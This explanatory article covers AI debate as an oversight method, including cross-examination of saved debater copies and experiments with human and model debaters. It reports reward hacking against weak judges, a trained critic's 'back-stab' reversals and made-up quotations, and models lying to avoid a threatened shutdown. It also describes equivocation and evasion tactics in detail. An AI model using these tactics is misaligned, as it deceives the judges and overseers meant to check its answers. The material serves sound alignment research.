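# Cross-examination in AI debate: holding debaters to their earlier claims

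## AI debate and what it means to be held to a claim

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their overseers cannot check without help. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over an answer in front of a judge, who is a person or a weaker model. Training rewards the debater that the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

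A year later, a team at the same company staged debates between people standing in for AI systems. The debater defending a wrong answer could often evade challenges by changing what it claimed its earlier statements had meant. The team's remedy was cross-examination, named after the courtroom practice in which a lawyer questions a witness who has testified for the other side, pinning down details and looking for inconsistent answers. In AI debate, a debater questions a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made the disputed claim.

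### Rewarding answers that look right

Much of the training of current language models uses ratings from people, or from models standing in for them, to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's 2019 research on debate, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. It also describes an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional video clip its human evaluator was watching.

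Language models show the same effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase from the baseline. On a benchmark set in a marketplace, the same training increased the frequency of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

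Mathematics gives a cleaner test because the experimenter can look up the right answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style problems, with a weaker model's verdict as the only reward. As training went on, the reward rose while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept.

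Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by asking what help a judge in this position would need. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise when others are done well even without being able to do them. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice, so a second system might point them out. But an alleged flaw can also be hard to judge, and may itself be mistaken, so it calls for a reply, and so on. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until the judge can follow it.

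### The 2018 game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The last step makes the game zero-sum, which gives each debater a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues warn that if both were instead rewarded for seeming honest, they could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

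One model trains by self-play, arguing both sides and improving by competing against itself, as programs for Go and chess have done. Self-play also keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Even between equals, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter for any given setting.

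"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters recommending a holiday, one in Alaska and the other in Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of what one could say about either place. If the first debater had instead answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, it should have lost under the intended rules, even if Hawaii were the best destination, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The game therefore relied from the start on holding debaters to what they had said.

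Each debater in this game is free to choose its own answer, and researchers hope that with enough training both will choose the true one. Experimenters often instead assign one debater to be honest and the other to be dishonest. If the honest debater beats every dishonest one, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well should learn to be honest.

Irving and colleagues ran one such experiment, which gives a first measure of how much it helps to hold a dishonest debater to its answer. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, a small image classifier. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, which they could not falsify. When the dishonest debater had to name its false digit beforehand, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though its opponent could pick the false digit that best suited each image. When the dishonest debater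 won if the judge chose any wrong digit, it could change its lie during the debate, and the honest debater's share fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, the two figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Commitment made a large difference in this experiment, but the numbers themselves do not carry over to language, because the debaters were search programs with full access to the judge and revealing a pixel is very different from making an argument.

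### A way of training

Irving and colleagues proposed that AI systems debate during training and afterwards answer questions without debating. The hope is that a model which has learned that false answers lose debates will stop giving them. Users could also watch a debate and make up their own minds, which is how people tend to picture AI debate, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a later theoretical treatment, also uses debate for training. The models learn to win the game by self-play, and human raters supply only the limited number of judgements that the judge's side requires.

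Kenton and colleagues tested this in the mathematics experiment. They added a critic, played by the same model, which argued that the proposed solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and each player's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solution gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the rewards always sum to one, the players have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game. Debate modestly raised the best accuracy on unseen problems, from 72.6% with the judge alone to 74.7%, against 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The more useful result was that accuracy held up as training continued, since outside mathematics nobody would know when to stop. In early runs without a word limit, the judge's bias towards length let the critic win almost every time by writing longer and longer objections.

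Results are more mixed without any training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used debates only to label answers as right or wrong. They found that adding a critic helped the weaker judge in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

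### Narrowing the dispute

A judge who cannot follow a whole argument may still be able to check one small piece of it. Recursive debate therefore makes a disputed sub-claim the subject of the next round. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers.

Suppose a debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Its opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to nine, so at least one must be wrong. The debater answers five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20, and the opponent disputes the five. The debater then divides that range again, claiming three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and the opponent disputes the two. A couple of rounds later, the debater is defending the claim that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check the additions and see that 9 is three times three. Each round halves the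 range, so a dispute over a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds.

In the version that Barnes and colleagues settled on, each debater makes two to four short claims for its position, then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can cede an objection, which adds it to that debater's own argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the final round decides the whole debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

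The hope for debate is that the honest debater can steer the exchange to the flaw in the other side's argument. A dishonest debater can then use only claims that would survive close inspection, and it is hard to argue for a false answer with only those. If the honest debater can't steer the exchange, the judge must weigh two long arguments as wholes, which was too difficult to begin with. Steering works only if the honest debater can find the flaw and the flaw stays in place. It does in arithmetic, but claims in ordinary language are easier to reinterpret, and a debater who reinterprets a claim after seeing the attack can move the flaw to a part of the argument that is no longer under discussion.

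### Context, copies and sampling

Language models differ from human witnesses in ways that affect such manoeuvres. A model generates text from its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its context, the text in front of it. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* calls the context a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains that in an ordinary chat, the system feeds the accumulated messages back into the model at every turn. The weights are the same for all users and do not change during a conversation, so a choice that the model never wrote down is gone by the next turn.

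They demonstrated this with a guessing game in which ChatGPT Voice was asked to think of a five-digit number and score the player's guesses. In all five games, it said that it had picked a number, but its answers became contradictory by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, it said that this was wrong. Five games on one account make a small sample, but *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with access only to the public conversation cannot guarantee both that the conversation leaves its secret undetermined and that its answers fit one fixed secret. Some newer systems do keep a model's private reasoning from turn to turn, so the model can record the secret there. For debate, this means that a model has access to earlier parts of the argument only if someone puts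 those parts of the transcript into its context.

Whoever runs a model can copy it in the middle of a conversation by saving the context, then restart from that point any number of times with a different question. Baldelli and colleagues did this to models hosting Hangman. They asked one copy to reveal the secret word and asked the others whether it was a particular candidate. Standard chat models could not reliably affirm the word they had revealed and reject the rest. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, copied games of Twenty Questions at a point where a few objects were still possible, and asked each copy about a different one. Without a threat, none of the three models they tested ever denied every object. When told that losing meant being shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in about 27%, while GPT-4o still never did.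 Each "no" would have seemed innocent on its own, so the contradiction shows only when someone compares the copies' answers.

Copies can also disagree by chance. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, a model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system draws one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the system always take the most likely token, which should remove the variation but often does not. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by the same laboratory in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs. Marioriyad and colleagues used temperature zero and attributed all differences between copies to the model's hidden choice. That is too confident, because some of the differences could be noise, though noise would hardly explain a jump from none to 42%. Because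 answers can vary by chance, a questioner has to ask more than once to find out what a debater would say.

### A working sense of commitment

Here, being committed to a claim means keeping later answers consistent with it and defending it if challenged. It also means that a speaker who will no longer defend the claim must withdraw it openly, so that everyone can see which other claims fail without it. Philosophers of dialogue have more exacting theories, but these three requirements are enough to describe what goes wrong in a debate.

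In the 2018 game, a debater who withdraws a claim loses, for example by switching from Alaska to Hawaii. The 2019 rules let a debater concede an objection and continue with an amended argument. In both cases, making a claim doesn't change the model's weights, so only the transcript, the rules and the reward can hold a debater to it.

Consistency is the easiest of the three to check, but it is a weaker constraint than it looks. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host for their guessing game that never picks a number. At each turn, the host gives an answer that fits at least one remaining number, so it never contradicts itself. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average to beat it, the same as against an honest host. Another host, also consistent, always gave the answer that left the most numbers possible, which raised the average to 8.37 guesses. A debater could likewise settle what it meant only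 when a question forced it to, and each time in its own favour.

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that the host of the guessing game publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the number before the first guess, so that the player can check the number against it at the end. A debater's meaning is harder to fix in advance. Under the 2019 rules, a claim and its supporting argument had to fit into 250 characters, which is seldom enough to say exactly what every word refers to.

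## How debaters shift their position

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, the honest and the dishonest debater were people who both understood a problem that confused the judge. After trying several kinds of task, Barnes and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that depend on understanding a concept and need little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (The level stays the same.)

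The team struggled to find suitable questions. They wanted ones that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single insight would settle. A question about slinky springs caused trouble because videos showed what the spring does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. Several other questions had a second defensible answer, which the team noticed only while building the dishonest case.

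### Debates in free text

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of paid online workers and compare their verdicts with judges' answers before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers rushed, so the team brought in better judges and let them interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless judging was not the main problem.

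The team then set a stricter target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and participants should come away feeling that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. Barnes and colleagues report no measured success rate to compare with this target. Their evidence is the failures they observed, illustrated with a few examples.

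Much of the problem was evasion. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, and the judge would lose track of which objections were still unanswered. The dishonest debater could also pretend not to understand. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?", asked whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, and added a question about the honest debater's answers. A judge would find it hard to fault this reply, because the question about overall density is reasonable and a debater who was really confused might have written the same words.

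Debates of this kind tended not to close in on a disagreement. Each side repeated slightly different versions of its most persuasive point.

A dishonest debater could also control how the judge thought about the problem. It would break the problem down wrongly, then make claims that were each true but led, within that breakdown, to the wrong answer. The honest debater did worse when it spent its turns attacking such an argument than when it built its own case. The team therefore wanted both debaters to write at the same time, each making its own argument and attacking the other's. This also reduced any advantage from speaking first or last, which became a concern again when researchers began to train models on debates.

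### Stricter formats

The team tried to stop the evasions with formal styles of argument, commitments made in advance, and recursion. A debater can't avoid a weak point if the rules make it the only topic. But each format depends on everyone knowing what the claim under discussion means, and the dishonest debater could often decide that later.

Recursion made this worse in one respect, because it took a sentence out of the surrounding argument, which usually supplies part of its meaning. The 250-character limit left little space to restore that context. The judge could look at earlier rounds to understand the wording, but was supposed to decide the debate on the last round.

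A dishonest debater can shift position even when counting primes, where a false total seemed sure to expose them. Suppose the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". This argument fails at a different step depending on whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the second count is correct (5 and 7), but the debater has counted 5 twice, so adding the two counts gives the wrong total. If it doesn't, the counts can be added, but the second is wrong because 7 is the only prime left.

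Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern as follows. A debater wants to establish a false conclusion, Y, and offers two steps:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

Suppose a debater argues that X is true (step 1) and that X supports Y (step 2), but X has two reasonable readings. X is true on the first reading but does not support Y, while on the second it would support Y but is false. The debater can say it meant the first reading when the opponent attacks step 1 and the second when the opponent attacks step 2, even though no single reading makes both steps hold.

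The team compares this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend. Recursive debate rewards this tactic because only one step moves to the next round. By then the dishonest debater may be defending a true statement, and a judge who considers that statement carefully will rule in its favour.

### The iceberg

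The team saw the pattern in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases" (it pushes aside more water), so the water spills over.

An example makes the mistake easier to see. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg takes up 900 cubic centimetres below the waterline. Suppose 100 of these are air and 800 are ice. When the air escapes, water replaces it and the ice sinks until the ice alone takes up 900 cubic centimetres below the waterline. That is the same volume as before, so the water level stays the same and nothing spills.

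| Meaning of "its displacement" | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| Water pushed aside by the ice alone | Yes, from 800 to 900 cm³ | No, because the ice only takes over space that the air had filled |
| Water pushed aside by the ice and the trapped air together | No, it is 900 cm³ before and after | Yes, if the tub is full |

If the honest debater objects that the displacement does not increase, the dishonest debater says it meant the displacement of the ice. If the honest debater objects that the water would not spill, the dishonest debater says it meant the displacement of the whole iceberg, including the air. An increase in that displacement would push water out of a full tub.

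The dishonest debater doesn't need to have either meaning in mind when it writes the sentence, just as the guessing-game host never picks a number. It also never has to contradict itself in the final round, because that round covers only one of the two steps.

### Asking, penalising and explaining

The natural response is for the honest debater to ask its opponent what it meant before deciding which step to attack. This is enough if there are only two possible readings, because the opponent has to choose one and the honest debater can then attack the step that fails on that reading.

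Real phrases usually have more than two possible meanings. Barnes and colleagues list several choices hidden in "the displacement due to the iceberg". The iceberg may or may not include the air. Displacement may mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water displaced by the iceberg's weight. Weight may mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. The displaced substance may be water, air or both. If every combination made sense, there would be 18 readings. A question that settles one of these choices leaves the others open, and the answer contains new words that may also need explaining. When the judge can't read enough text to fix the meaning completely, at least two readings always remain, and the debater can choose between them after seeing the attack. Complexity theory has an exact version of this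 problem, for computations whose intermediate states are too large to write down.

Clarification also uses up characters and the judge's attention. In an ordinary debate, the debater answering has read everything so far and can often guess the purpose of a question. The team eventually removed this advantage by cross-examining a saved copy of the debater.

Honest debaters also make ambiguous claims, because they have to explain the same unfamiliar concepts in the same 250 characters. A judge who ruled against anyone making an ambiguous claim would therefore penalise both sides, and could even favour the dishonest debater, who can choose a wrong answer that happens to be easy to state.

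The remaining option is to explain the trick to the judge. Barnes and colleagues suggest the honest debater could write that the other side first used the claim to argue that the total amount of displaced water increases, but is now defending only an increase in the displacement due to the ice. Their full wording takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance for objections. It also requires the judge to compare claims from two rounds while keeping two senses of a word apart, which recursion was meant to make unnecessary. The team reports that this approach works sometimes but not reliably. Floating ice is an easy case because most judges can understand volume and displacement, and the team expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts.

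Debaters can also falsely accuse an opponent of inconsistency. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one solution correctly found two values of *x*, then separately checked and rejected a third. The critic claimed that this extra check contradicted the solution's own logic. The judge dismissed this false charge only after working through the algebra at length. A judge who can't do the algebra has to choose between the accusation and the denial, which may be no easier than answering the original question.

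### A trained critic that reversed its verdict

The debaters in 2019 were people trying to think up devious strategies. Until researchers trained AI systems on debates, they did not know whether the systems would learn similar strategies from the reward alone. In July 2026, a team in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, reported that one such system had learned a cruder strategy than the iceberg trick.

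The team used a format called propose-critique-decide, in which a proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic comments on it, and a judge decides whether the solution is valid. In the short version, the judge decides straight after the critique. In the long version, the proposer replies to the critique and the critic has the last word. The proposer and the critic write private reasoning before their opening turns.

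The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition maths problems. Copies of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both debaters and learned by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The judge, which was not trained, was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems.

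Two baselines had no critic. The team expected the poorest results from the one where the judge rated the solution alone, and the best from the one where the reward came from the correct answers.

Solution accuracy on unseen problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate fell between the two baselines, as the team had hoped. With the stronger judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

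The judge's verdicts, by contrast, became less accurate. In the long version with the weak judge, accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely. According to the transcripts, this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often for falling short of a complete proof. In the long version, the critic also learned a strategy the team called "back-stab", in which it said in its first critique that a solution appeared correct, then declared the same solution incorrect in its final turn.

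The critic's approval probably helped because it gave the proposer nothing to rebut. By the time the critic condemned the solution, the proposer had no turns left. The critic could take back what it had said when nobody could reply, so it did not need an ambiguous phrase.

The contradiction was probably visible to the judge. The judge's prompt may have left out parts of the transcript, but the critic gave its approval in its public first turn, not in its private reasoning. The team's explanation, that the weak judge seemed unable to resist the strong language, also fits a judge that had both statements and ignored the conflict. If so, questioning was not needed to expose the contradiction, because the judge could already see it and did not penalize the critic for it.

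The solutions could keep improving because training compared the proposer's reward for each attempt with the average over eight attempts at the same question. Even if the judge rejects most solutions, training still favors good ones as long as the judge rejects them slightly less often than bad ones. Kenton and colleagues similarly accept a critic that lies, provided the answers are correct, because they keep only the first answer for later use. But the difference in rejection rates between good and bad solutions shrinks as the critic gets better at persuading the judge to reject correct ones, and if the judge rejected every solution, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

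This is early evidence. The main comparison comes from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the baseline without a critic. Kenton and colleagues say the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and think this led the team to handicap it by limiting how much it could write before answering. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the gain in accuracy than on the reversal, which anyone can read in the transcripts. The transcripts don't show how often such reversals would occur with other models and formats.

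### Rules about the last word

Human competitive debating has a rule against this kind of surprise. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a response to an earlier presentation of the MATS work, describes the version used in American policy debate. Each speaker first gives a constructive speech, which sets out arguments, and later a rebuttal, which may only continue arguments already made. The order of the teams also flips before the rebuttals, so the side proposing a change speaks both first and last. Under these rules, a critic could not approve a solution and then raise its first objection in the closing turn.

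The rule still needs a judge who notices and disregards new arguments, and the weak judge in the MATS runs showed little sign of being able to do so. One commenter on the post points out that conceding makes no sense in propose-critique-decide unless the rules reward it. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, so sincere agreement loses and training leaves only insincere agreement.

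*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) tests a format without this pressure. Its critic reasons privately about whether to agree with the solution, and both debaters can see that reasoning for the rest of the debate. Rebuttals did not help in that format, so ending the debate after the critic's first speech would have prevented reversals without reducing accuracy. But rebuttals helped in some other experiments, so cutting them is not a general fix.

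### Other changes of position

The critic in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues spoke only once per debate, so it could not reverse itself in the same way, but its behaviour changed over the course of training. Early on it often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because the reward had overridden the instructions. The critic broke no commitment by changing its strategy, but the change suggests that telling a critic to be fair will not prevent back-stabbing if unfairness wins debates.

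The same critic also exploited ambiguity. If the problem didn't make clear whether the numbers were real or complex, for example, the critic would treat this as a fault in the solution. This sometimes won it a few of the judge's votes but seldom a majority. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic regularly made up quotations from the solution. It was then misrepresenting its opponent's position instead of shifting its own, which a judge could have discovered by checking the text.

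A model may also reverse itself without bad intent. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a critic with its private reasoning turned off to save money. With no chance to think first, the model would name a flaw, withdraw it as mistaken, and go through several more before settling on a real error. The group remarks, without having measured the effect, that the judge would by then be very suspicious of the critic, even when its final objection was right. If the effect is real, a rule that punished every change of position would penalise both this critic and the back-stabbing one, although only this critic openly withdrew its claims because they were wrong.

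## Questioning a saved copy of the debater

Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination to stop debaters from deciding what an earlier claim meant after seeing the opponent's attack on it. The opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that has not seen the attack.

Barnes described where the idea came from in an interview on Filan's podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2021). Barnes first considered making each debater list every claim it might need, so that later moves could refer only to those claims. But nobody can write such a list, because a debate can go in too many directions and the opponent will look for a question the list doesn't cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what the debater learned later.

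A saved copy serves the same purpose as the list, but it generates only the answers that someone asks for. When a debater finishes a claim, its weights and context already determine how likely it is to give each possible answer to any question about that claim. The copy preserves both, so the opponent can question it later to find out what the debater would have said.

Questioning a saved copy also let the team define a statement's meaning as whatever the debater would have said it meant right after writing it, before learning how the debate went on.

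The definition leaves out anything the author had not yet worked out. One reader of the team's post suggested letting a debater ask whether to eat whatever the other debater thinks best for dinner. A reply pointed out that a copy of the questioner could not say whether this amounts to asking about potatoes, only that it does if the other debater favours them.

The definition also doesn't cover the question that starts the debate, because no debater wrote it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano addressed this by adding a "question-definer", a person who knew about as much physics as the judge. Debaters could ask this person what the wording of the problem meant. The question-definer saw these queries but not the debate, so the answers could not favour either side.

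### The 2019 rules

A debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. The procedure is as follows:

1. The debater picks an earlier claim, an objection, or an answer from a previous cross-examination.
2. It writes a question about that text, using at most 200 characters.
3. Whoever runs the debate makes a copy of the text's author as it was directly after writing the text.
4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
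5. The questioner may repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to use.
6. The transcript shows the judge the chosen question and answer where the questioner's argument would have gone, and says which debater gave the answer.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it doesn't take up the judge's time. A debater can try several questions, learn from the answers, and then show the judge one exchange or none.

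Because a copy of the debater is also saved after each answer, the questioner can follow up in two ways. It can put the second question to a new copy that has no memory of the first answer, which tests whether the two answers agree. Or it can question the copy saved just after the first answer, which will take that answer into account. The second way suits a phrase like "the displacement due to the iceberg", whose meaning depends on several separate choices. If separate copies were asked about each choice, their answers might combine into a meaning that none of them had in mind.

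The copy sees the question, and the wording can reveal what has happened since the copy was saved. If the honest debater asks, "So you accept that the water might not spill?", the copy can guess which step is under attack. A neutral question about the meaning of a word reveals much less. The copy has also read its own argument and may know where the weak points are, but it can't tell from this which one the opponent will choose.

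Debaters can also use cross-examination before any dispute arises. Each can make the other take a position on a question at any point. The judge can treat any claim they agree on as true, because under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge must assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. That is a large assumption when one model plays both sides. Barnes and colleagues argue that it doesn't harm the theory, since an honest debater only has to beat dishonest opponents, but they had not worked out how it would affect training.

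### Nine primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on the false claim that there are nine primes up to 20. The dispute narrows to the argument described earlier, that there are five primes up to 10 because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

Before objecting to either count, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =, which makes it hard to give a vague answer. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater now knows that the second count is wrong and objects to it.

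The final round is about whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10. The judge sees the question and answer beneath the objection, checks the numbers from 6 to 10, and finds that only 7 is prime.

If the copy had said that the range includes 5, the honest debater would have accepted both counts and objected to the addition, which counts 5 twice. Whether the range includes 10 makes no difference, because 10 is not prime.

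Without the copy's answer, the honest debater would have to guess which step to attack, and the dishonest debater could then choose the meaning that makes that step hold. Once the answer is in the transcript, the dishonest debater can do this only by contradicting its own words.

Knowing the answer also protects the honest debater from the rule that lets its opponent choose which challenged objection to pursue. If the honest debater had to guess, it might object to both steps, and the opponent would pick the objection it could survive. Having heard the answer, the honest debater can raise just the objection that will succeed.

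A saved copy isn't strictly necessary here, because the honest debater asks its question straight after the dishonest debater's argument, when the live debater has no more information than the copy. The copy becomes useful a round or two later, when the live debater knows which step the honest debater is disputing.

### Consistent, inconsistent and evasive answers

The general argument for cross-examination applies to any dishonest debater who claims that X is true and that X implies a false conclusion, Y. Under any single meaning of X, at least one of these two claims is false, so the debater has to avoid settling on a meaning.

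When the honest debater asks what X means, the copies can respond in three ways:

- They give the same answer each time. The honest debater attacks whichever step is false on that meaning.
- They give conflicting answers. The honest debater shows the conflict to the judge.
- They avoid the question. The honest debater shows the judge the evasive answer if the dishonest debater later relies on the point.

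Barnes and colleagues give an example of the last case. Asked whether it agrees with some claim C, a debater might reply that C is framed in the wrong way and is neither true nor false. That could be reasonable, but a debater who has said it should not be able to use C later to support its own argument. The debater loses the use of C but not necessarily the debate, so it can still be evasive about claims it doesn't need. Barnes and colleagues argue that the debater must make some specific claims to reach its conclusion, and that it can't be evasive about those.

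For the iceberg debate, Barnes and colleagues suggest asking whether the iceberg's displacement refers to the volume below the waterline "of ice and air, or only of ice", and then go through the possible answers.

If the copies usually say that they mean only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling.

If the saved copies usually say that they mean the ice and the air, the team would have the honest debater attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower by arguing that the air escapes and doesn't sink. A more direct reply is that the total displacement stays the same.

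If the copies refuse to answer, or say that neither description is right, the honest debater rephrases the question to address their complaint. If they still won't answer, the debater quotes their replies to show that they are being evasive. Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope this will work.

The question takes about 130 characters and the answer can be a few words, so the exchange is shorter than an explanation of the trick. With cross-examination, the judge reads what the dishonest debater said it meant, then considers one step using that meaning.

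To choose the right attack, the honest debater must know what the copies usually answer. It can find out by asking them. Barnes told Filan that it should also know what its opponent is planning to answer, because both debaters are copies of one model and the plan was for them to share activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

One commenter on the team's post was unconvinced, arguing that two copies of a person racing each other on separate puzzles would each focus on their own and learn little about the other's. Someone replied that the two debaters could be two outputs of a single shared model, and that they were less uncertain about this point than about whether anything in this direction would work at all. The disagreement hardly matters for a phrase like "between 5 and 10", which takes only a few questions to settle, but it matters more in a long argument, where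 the honest debater has to know which of thousands of phrases to ask about.

Barnes and colleagues also expect cross-examination to help with concepts that a single question can't clarify. Because the opponent might ask a copy about any detail, the debater in effect has to construct its whole argument at the start and stand by it. They call this argument hand-wavy. It works only if the honest debater can always find a way to show the judge that a set of answers is inconsistent.

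### Asking the same question ten times

Barnes told Filan that if a copy answers at random, "you can just ask several times and see a contradiction." The number of times needed depends on how often the answer changes. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from the team.

Suppose that a copy gives one of two conflicting answers, the first with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, and that each copy's answer is independent of the others. After *k* questions, the chance that every answer was the first one is *p*^*k*, and the chance that every answer was the second is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of having seen both is therefore

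1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Probability of the more common answer | Both appear in 3 questions | Both appear in 10 questions | Both appear in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 10% | 63% |

Asking the saved copy the same question ten times will nearly always expose a debater that picks its answer by tossing a coin. It will usually miss a debater that changes its answer one time in a hundred, but that debater gains little because it is, for practical purposes, committed to its usual answer. The honest debater hears that answer ten times, attacks the step that is false under the meaning given, and can show that answer if the opponent changes its story.

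Rare variation is more dangerous to honest debaters. Under the 2019 rules, the questioner can ask ten times and show the judge only the worst answer. An honest debater who explains itself badly one time in ten will give at least one bad answer in 65% of such attempts. Even if it does so only one time in a hundred, a dishonest questioner who asks ten questions about each of twenty claims in a long argument will find at least one bad answer about 87% of the time.

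The judge therefore has to tell a slip from a real change of meaning. Sometimes this is easy. A commenter on the team's post gave the example of one copy saying "dog" and another saying "canine", where the difference usually doesn't matter. Another commenter asked whether an honest argument might use one term in two senses, as when *x* stands for 2 in one place and 4 in another because someone squared it in between. The commenter thought the surrounding argument would normally make this clear. But judges often see claims without that argument, which is why the team needed cross-examination, and an honest debater quoted out of context might need several sentences to explain the quote.

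Showing the judge how many copies gave each answer would make cherry-picking much less effective, though the judge would have to read a little more. The honest debater could also be allowed to question its own saved copies and show what they usually say. The team's outline of the rules mentions only questions to the other debater, but the formal definition in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows questions to copies of either debater.

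The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If the system always picks the most likely token, ten copies will give nearly the same answer, so repeating the question reveals very little. The questioner then has to reword it. Rewording may expose a debater whose answer depends on the phrasing, but it also lets the debater excuse inconsistent answers by saying that the questions were different.

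### Evasion and the evidence so far

Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about cross-examination but thought that some dishonest strategy might still break it, "likely involving some amount of evasion and inconsistency." They did not describe one. In the iceberg debate, for example, some copies might say that "displacement" has its ordinary meaning, others that it means the ice "together with its effect on the water", and a few that the question poses a false choice. No two of these answers clearly contradict each other, and the opponent could not tell from any of them which step to attack.

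The honest debater would then have to persuade the judge that the answers are evasive. This was difficult in the free-text debates. Cross-examination makes it somewhat easier, because the honest debater can rephrase the question many times without taking the judge's time, then show the judge the most obviously unhelpful reply. But the judge still sees only a short exchange about an unfamiliar subject. An honest debater must also sometimes reply that a question offers a false choice, and its opponent can quote that reply as evidence of evasion.

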